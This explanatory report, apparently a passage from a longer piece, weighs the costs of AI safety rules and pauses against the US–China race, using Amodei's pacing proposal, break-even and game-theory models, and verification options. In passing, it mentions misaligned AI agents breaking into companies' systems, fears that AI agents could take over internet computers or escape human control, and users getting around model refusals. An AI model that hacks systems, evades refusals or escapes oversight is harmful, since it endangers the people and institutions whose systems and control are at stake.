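The threat of hacking may have persuaded him to act because it was immediate and would hit the United States whether or not it was ahead. An attacker who obtains a dangerous model can use it against the country that built it. China's registration system also addresses a danger its rulers fear for themselves, and the European Commission threatened to recall models only after agents had broken into other companies' systems. In each case, the government acted on a danger it could already see. The danger of losing control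 of a much more capable system is harder to demonstrate in advance, and neither Washington nor Beijing has a binding rule that deals with it directly.

It is hard to say how much stricter American rules would be without China. Before weakening the June order, Trump said he was worried about losing the lead, so the race probably had some effect. But he has also cut environmental rules without such a race to justify it, and AI companies would have lobbied against regulation anyway. The Senate's September draft will be a better test, because senators would have to agree to let the government block an American model while a Chinese one was only a few months behind.

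## How much speed would caution cost, and when is the trade worth making?

Senators who want the power to block a dangerous model will hear that America can't slow down, because China would win. That argument holds only if precautions would delay America significantly, America's lead is too short to absorb the delay, China wouldn't slow down too, and falling behind would be worse than the extra risk of disaster from hurrying. Politicians mostly argue about the last condition, but we can at least estimate the numbers behind the first two.

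### The cost of testing and reporting

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the safety tax of the rules then under discussion, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Apart from publishing and reporting requirements, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill mainly called for tests of whether a model could cause mass casualties. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that ran similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. Training a next-generation model would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

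People at AI labs told him that the real burden would be staff time, complexity and delay, and suggested that the total would be about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. By his estimate, America had about ten times China's compute, so a 2% increase in costs would reduce the ratio to about 9.8.

Alexander thought the tenfold advantage in compute was worth one to two years. On that scale, the 2% of compute that he estimated the rules would add comes to three to six days. If the rules added 20%, ten times his estimate, the delay would be one to two months.

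The measured lead in late 2026 was only three to nine months, but a delay of a few days would still use up little of it. The bigger weakness of the estimate is that it converts delay into a monetary cost. A rich company can buy more chips to offset the cost of testing, but spending more can't shorten a mandatory 60-day wait.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei wants a rule of that kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, having companies in democracies agree on limits, and coordinating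 with authoritarian governments where possible.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned this into an outline for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and let the evaluators in. The government could block a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities. A company that built a much more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later ones.

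Anthropic adopted a 14-day version immediately, as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure on Anthropic to keep up and satisfy investors.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much delay these steps would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer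 wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

The result is very different for the six-week delay in pretraining, which in Lifland's model would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Yet *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a precaution can lose a company customers while hardly slowing AI. Amodei is thinking of Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google, and Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI arrives.

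American labs have so far made some pauses without falling far behind. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September. In mid-November, OpenAI still had the second-ranked model, but a training pause may take months to affect the rankings.

A law that imposed the full 60 to 90 days would put America's lead at much greater risk. If that lead is three months, a two-month delay would leave one month, and a five-month delay would put China ahead. If the lead is nine months, America would stay ahead in either case. Amodei himself says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). So the claim that America can't take precautions without losing its lead is wrong about testing and reporting, but could be right about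 long delays.

### What the extra time would buy

A delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it well. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter now. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study those problems. Anthropic says it used its six-week delay to move staff into security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

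But Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and his waiting period would add only a few months. Lifland thinks even a year or two is too little, because making superintelligence safe would take many years. America's lead is not that long, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he thinks America should go as slowly as it could without losing.

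They also disagree about how to enforce a slowdown. Amodei prefers an agency that blocks models with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. This would reward companies for making their models safer. Lifland would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid disputes over each model. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that companies could game limits on compute fairly easily. Presumably a lab could label some of its research as product work.

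### When the follower depends on the leader

If America waited, China would slow down somewhat too, because some of its progress depends on America's. Chinese labs can distil American models, read American papers, and learn from a release that an approach works, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1. The comparisons above are all based on China continuing at full speed.

Suppose America is three months ahead and delays everything by two months. If China relies entirely on its own research, the lead falls to one month. If China can only copy American work, it has to wait too, and the lead stays at three months. If half of China's progress comes from copying, the lead falls to about two months.

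In 2026 the two governments argued about how much Chinese labs copy. In July Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and called for tighter export controls (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

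Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chan's view is closer to theirs, since he credits Chinese labs with a lot of original work.

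The American accusation of distillation weakens the claim that America can't slow down. If distillation is the main reason China is close, Chinese labs would have less to copy during an American slowdown and would find it hard to overtake. The Chinese account is more worrying for an American who wants to wait, because labs that do their own research can keep advancing.

The effect of waiting also depends on what the leader holds back. Amodei's waiting period restricts research but not sales. If an American company sold its new model during the wait, a Chinese lab could distil it or use it to write code for its own next model, while the company that built it could not. Delaying the release instead would prevent that, but the company could then use the model privately to move faster. An American company that fell behind could also learn from Chinese labs, which publish many of their best models.

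### A break-even calculation

Suppose precautions do cost America some of its lead. Whether they are still worth taking depends on how bad it would be to fall behind, and how much danger they remove. Let leading without a disaster be worth 1, a disaster be worth 0, and trailing without a disaster be worth L, somewhere in between. Then

value = (1 − disaster risk) × [chance of leading × 1 + chance of trailing × L].

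In a hypothetical case, racing gives America an 80% chance of leading, while caution lowers that to 70% but cuts the risk of disaster to 5%. If L, the value of second place, is 0.6 (disappointing but tolerable), caution is worth 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.836. Racing is worth 0.92 before accounting for its risk of disaster, so it is the better choice only if that risk is below about 9%. If L is 0.2, because a Chinese lead would be terrible, racing is the better choice up to a risk of about 14%.

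These numbers are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with the price of caution. The table gives the highest disaster risk at which racing still pays, if the risk under caution is always 5%:

| Value of trailing (L) | Caution cuts the chance of leading from 80% to 78% | To 70% | To 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| 0 | 7% | 17% | 41% |

A testing rule that costs a few days probably belongs in the left-hand column, where even someone who thinks second place is worthless should accept it if it removes two or three percentage points of risk. A long wait that used up most of the lead would belong in the right-hand column and would have to remove far more risk. The choice also depends on how well caution works. With L at 0.6 and the chance of leading cut to 70%, if a delay brought the risk down only to 8%, racing would still be the better choice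 as long as its own risk was no higher than 12%.

The formula leaves out any risk that the rival creates. If a leading China had a 20% chance of causing its own disaster, trailing would be worth 0.48 instead of 0.6, and the break-even point would rise from about 9% to 10.5%. The formula also assumes that China's behaviour is fixed, although China could respond to American haste by hurrying, and could find it easier to hold back if America did.

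Nobody knows the true disaster risk, so the calculation can't show who is right, but it helps show where people disagree. Amodei and President Trump, for example, differ much more about the danger of AI than about the danger of China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he shares the fear of a low L. Trump told reporters in September that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). If the risk is close to zero, racing is worthwhile at almost any value of L.

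### The case for speed

Trump says that America is ahead, that he wants to keep it that way, and that winning would help the country deal with the risks. He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao (2026), *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). David Sacks, his former AI czar, has made the case in more detail. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He argued that the labs were free to slow down by themselves and should be held accountable through product liability instead of government approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells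 Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

A stronger case for speed doesn't depend on AI being safe. Voters in a democracy can remove leaders who misuse powerful AI, but a dictatorship with much better AI than anyone else might never lose power, at home or abroad. Chinese police have already used facial recognition to reduce protest. If that lead could become permanent, L might be close to zero. A Chinese lab that got ahead might also take fewer precautions than an American one, in which case American restraint would mean that a less careful developer carried out the most dangerous stage of development.

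Delay also causes deaths, which the formula leaves out. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, a year's delay would mean many more deaths like that, and they would be more certain than an AI disaster.

Being first can improve safety too. Because Anthropic was the first to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos, selected organisations had about two months to repair their software before a similar model went on general sale. If a less careful developer had built such a model first, those organisations might have had no warning.

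### Replies to the case for speed

The Mythos example supports Trump's claim that winning helps with the risks, but only for dangers that come from other people's AI. Winning would not help if an American company lost control of its own system. Courts can hold a company liable for damage after it happens, but no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Mowshowitz also agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China.

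Chips are the most important of those. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Selling advanced chips directly to China could cut that ratio to about two. Alexander estimates that safety rules would reduce it far less, from 10 to 9.8. Yet Sacks, who warned that regulation would lose the race, also worked to loosen the controls on chips. Scissors and Wong (2026) likewise argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington as a whole can't claim to want to win while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

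Regulation could still do harm, since a country can make two mistakes at once. Alexander himself worries about rules on how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 law would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their systems every year for discrimination. Rules like that apply to thousands of small organisations that can't spread the cost of compliance over a huge training run. They could also slow the spread of AI through the economy, which is the part of the race he thinks China is most likely to win.

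Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. The security that stops a model from breaking out of a data centre also makes it harder for a spy to steal the model, and tracking where chips go would make them harder to smuggle. If Chinese labs rely heavily on American models, better protection would slow those labs down with little burden on the companies protecting their models.

Haste can also cause delays later if a failure turns customers or governments against AI. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX, which Boeing had rushed, for 20 months after two crashes. Alexander expects governments to overreact to an AI catastrophe, as they did with air travel after the attacks of September 2001. Leicht thinks a deliberate slowdown could protect the industry from something worse, such as politicians shutting down a lab or banning new models because they have no better tool ready.

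It is harder to show that accidents have slowed AI adoption so far. People may forgive a chatbot's mistakes more easily than a plane crash, and the breaches of 2026 did little visible harm to most users. The risk of a blunt government response is better established. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of America's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, not for any technical or business reason. The shutdown lasted four days longer than the wait Anthropic has now imposed on itself.

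## Could the United States and China slow down together?

If both countries slowed down by the same amount, neither would fall behind, so the main drawback of slowing down alone would disappear. But each might do even better by secretly continuing while the other slowed down. An agreement would therefore have to define what it limits, give each side a good chance of detecting cheating, and leave enough time to respond before the cheater won.

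### What to limit

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies extinction risks from AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement based on compute. Governments would ban training runs above a set size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres.

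He focuses on training because it is much easier to control than the use of trained models. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The files for the best open-weight models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

A limit on compute also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Estimates of this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the low estimate and about 28 at the high one. Governments would therefore have to restrict some research as well, which is harder to check than chips. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but that would be far less effective once AI systems could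 do the research.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long a pause might last. In the paper's scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their models but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because at first 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader has that long to notice and restart its own programme.

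Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. Gan assumes that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute, so a secret programme that starts a year later can work at double the speed. The leader then has less time to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

Gan then asks whether cheating would pay. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other side catches it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. Its expected payoff from cheating is therefore

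chance of being caught × 1 + chance of escaping × 3.2.

This falls to 2.5 when the chance of being caught is about 32%, so inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss it about 68% of the time. But inspectors need that 32% chance of catching a cheater while there is still time to respond. As that time shrinks, they have to work faster, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring.

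| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months, but if it were twice as expensive, the countries would never sign. If the leader needed a month to restart its programme, the 18.9-month limit would fall to 14.8 months. If both countries made a verified promise to do the same safety research, the limit would rise to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to each of them.

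Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. He also treats overtaking the leader's frozen model as a victory in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes that model, but once the leader restarts, it still reaches the final stage of AI development first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

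The benefit of a pause is uncertain too. In the model, a two-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the pause cuts the chance from 99% to 79%.

### Why near-equals are harder to hold to a deal

A follower that relies on its own research catches up faster, because it doesn't run out of things to copy. If it had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in the main example. If the two countries' models were equally good, whichever cheated would move ahead immediately, so an agreement could work only if a short lead was not decisive. The agreement could last 12.4 months if a lead had to reach 12 months to be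 decisive, but it could never start if six months were enough.

China is probably closer to America than Gan's follower is to his leader. The follower's own research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute, while China has between a ninth and a seventh of America's compute. If Chinese labs used theirs as productively as American labs do, Gan's results imply that the last workable date would fall between 2.5 and 8 months into a pause. A country that wanted a long pause would need much cheaper monitoring, or a limit on new data centres as well as on research.

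### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and ruins both countries. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win.

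Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss be worth 0, and a loss of control cost C. Suppose two equal states face a moderately uncertain race, so that racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 68%. Racing is then worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), compared with 0.5 for pausing. Putting these numbers into the paper's formulas gives three possibilities:

- If C is below about 0.76, both states race.
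- If C is between 0.76 and about 2.2, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above 2.2, both states pause whatever they expect.

If small advantages matter more, so that racing raises the chance of winning to 82%, the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

This differs from Gan's result because the two models make different assumptions about how bad a catastrophe is. In Gan's example, a catastrophe gives a country a payoff of zero, and cheating is worth that risk. Roussel and colleagues allow the payoff to be far below zero. If it were −7 in Gan's example, where surviving with full control is worth 5, cheating would no longer be worth the risk, even without inspectors.

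The two models also define a pause differently. In Gan's, countries that pause stop improving their AI. In the other, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, which makes pausing much more attractive. Each state also chooses only once, so none can cheat later or respond to cheating.

The last difference is that a lead has opposite effects. For Gan, it gives the leader time to respond, whereas in the one-choice model it mainly encourages the follower to gamble. If one state's lead is twice what racing would gain, the follower agrees to pause only if C is above about 1.9, compared with 0.76 for equal states. A lead therefore helps an agreement only if the leader can monitor the follower.

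Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. (Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) Some of their evidence is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 order on safety testing, which President Trump has revoked. Qiushi's warning about human survival is better evidence about China, though it doesn't show how much the Party would give up to avoid the danger.

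### What inspectors could check

Governments could begin some kinds of inspection without inventing anything, but the most useful kinds still need new technology.

| What the other side wants to know | Possible today | Only proposed, or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has | Records from the few factories that make them, customs data and visits to large data centres | A full count that includes smuggled chips and military sites |
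| Whether a known data centre is training a banned model | Switching the chips off and letting foreign inspectors confirm it | Monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use without exposing secrets |
| Whether chips will obey agreed limits | Nothing reliable | Chips with built-in controls |
| What a model can do | Tests by outsiders with access to the lab | Proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or would never use it |
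| Whether a secret programme exists | Spying and interviews with researchers | Proof that there is none |

Switching chips off is the surest check on a data centre, but Barnett calls it a last resort because it also stops all the chips' useful work. Better monitoring would let a hospital's chatbot keep running while inspectors looked for banned training. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the technology for verifying what an AI system can do as "relatively nascent", and cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls could take several more years to develop.

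Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to find. Governments may lose this advantage if chips spread more widely, so waiting for perfect monitoring could make an agreement harder to verify. But an agreement that relied on today's methods would have to either let foreigners into some of the two militaries' most secret buildings or leave those buildings out.

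### Showing restraint without a treaty

A country could also act alone to reassure its rival. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This would restrain how it uses AI rather than how it builds it, but could still slow a race. In the two-team model, a follower that fears defeat less has less reason to cut corners on safety, so the leader can be more careful.

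An aggressive country has as much reason as a peaceful one to appear restrained until it is powerful enough to attack. If America spent a billion dollars to show good intentions, Beijing could reasonably conclude that world domination would be worth far more. A public promise is a little better, because breaking it would damage America's reputation, but a country that dominated the world might not care. A later president could also have different intentions.

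A more promising option is for America to place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if America kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than everything America could gain by attacking, and governments have almost no experience with such arrangements. Developers could also train American models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but users can often get around such refusals, and China would have no easy way to confirm that the American military's copies had the same training.

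Patell and Guest think these measures would probably fail if China were certain that America would gain overwhelming power and use it. China is not certain, and several weak signals together might be enough to keep it from attacking first. These signals might do less to stop it from racing, since a government can doubt that its rival will attack and still want better AI.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the two powers can agree on binding limits now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. They would warn each other about new dangers and share methods of testing for them. The United States has more experience with frontier safety research, and China has more with requiring by law that models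 be registered and tested.

Some safety methods also make models more capable. Sheehan would share one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. He would not loosen chip controls in exchange for more safety work from Beijing, because he thinks a government that needs concessions to take safety seriously will do the work half-heartedly.

Sheehan's approach needs no inspectors and little trust. In a technical conversation, officials can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, even if they can't tell whether it will act. That would help correct the belief that the other side takes no precautions, a belief each government can use to justify its own haste. But it wouldn't slow either country down, because a lab could adopt every test its rival recommended and still race. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

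### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The dialogue would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The United States and China would need such tools before they could make a verifiable deal to slow down.

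In September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for coordinating a slowdown with China, shortly before Xi was due in Washington. Neither government welcomed the idea. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

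Chinese commentators also suspected a trick. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) reports experts' view that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China and keep their lead. The commentators could cite Amodei's own essay as support. In it he called for a slowdown, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

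A pause really would favour the leader, because both countries would stop where they were, with China behind. That doesn't show that Amodei's fears are insincere. In Gan's main example, the two countries would share control equally if they raced, so the follower gains as much from cooperating as the leader does. If the leader could expect 55% of the control instead, the agreement would last only 10.8 months, and at 60% it would last 2.9 months. America could make a pause more attractive to China by selling it more chips, but China could then catch up faster if it cheated.

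Chinese opinion may also be more mixed than official hostility suggests. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that people in China's technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but not flatly opposed.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American list, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily, 2026) gives the Chinese one. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and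 a communication channel for AI incidents.

These are the firmest commitments of the year because both governments put them in writing, but they only require the two sides to talk. Neither government has said what counts as an incident, so it is unclear whether Washington would have to report, for example, an American AI agent breaking into a Chinese company's network. The Chinese list adds a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible".

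The lists also differ on a small point, the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. One government's account of an agreement is therefore not enough to show what the other accepted.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The November talks call for even more caution. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little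 detail.

The claim about military decisions comes from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who made it on television after the trip and is quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one side's spoken account. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

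Bessent also gave two versions of the agreement, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even a clear rule would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

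Neither leader announced any limit on training or research. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
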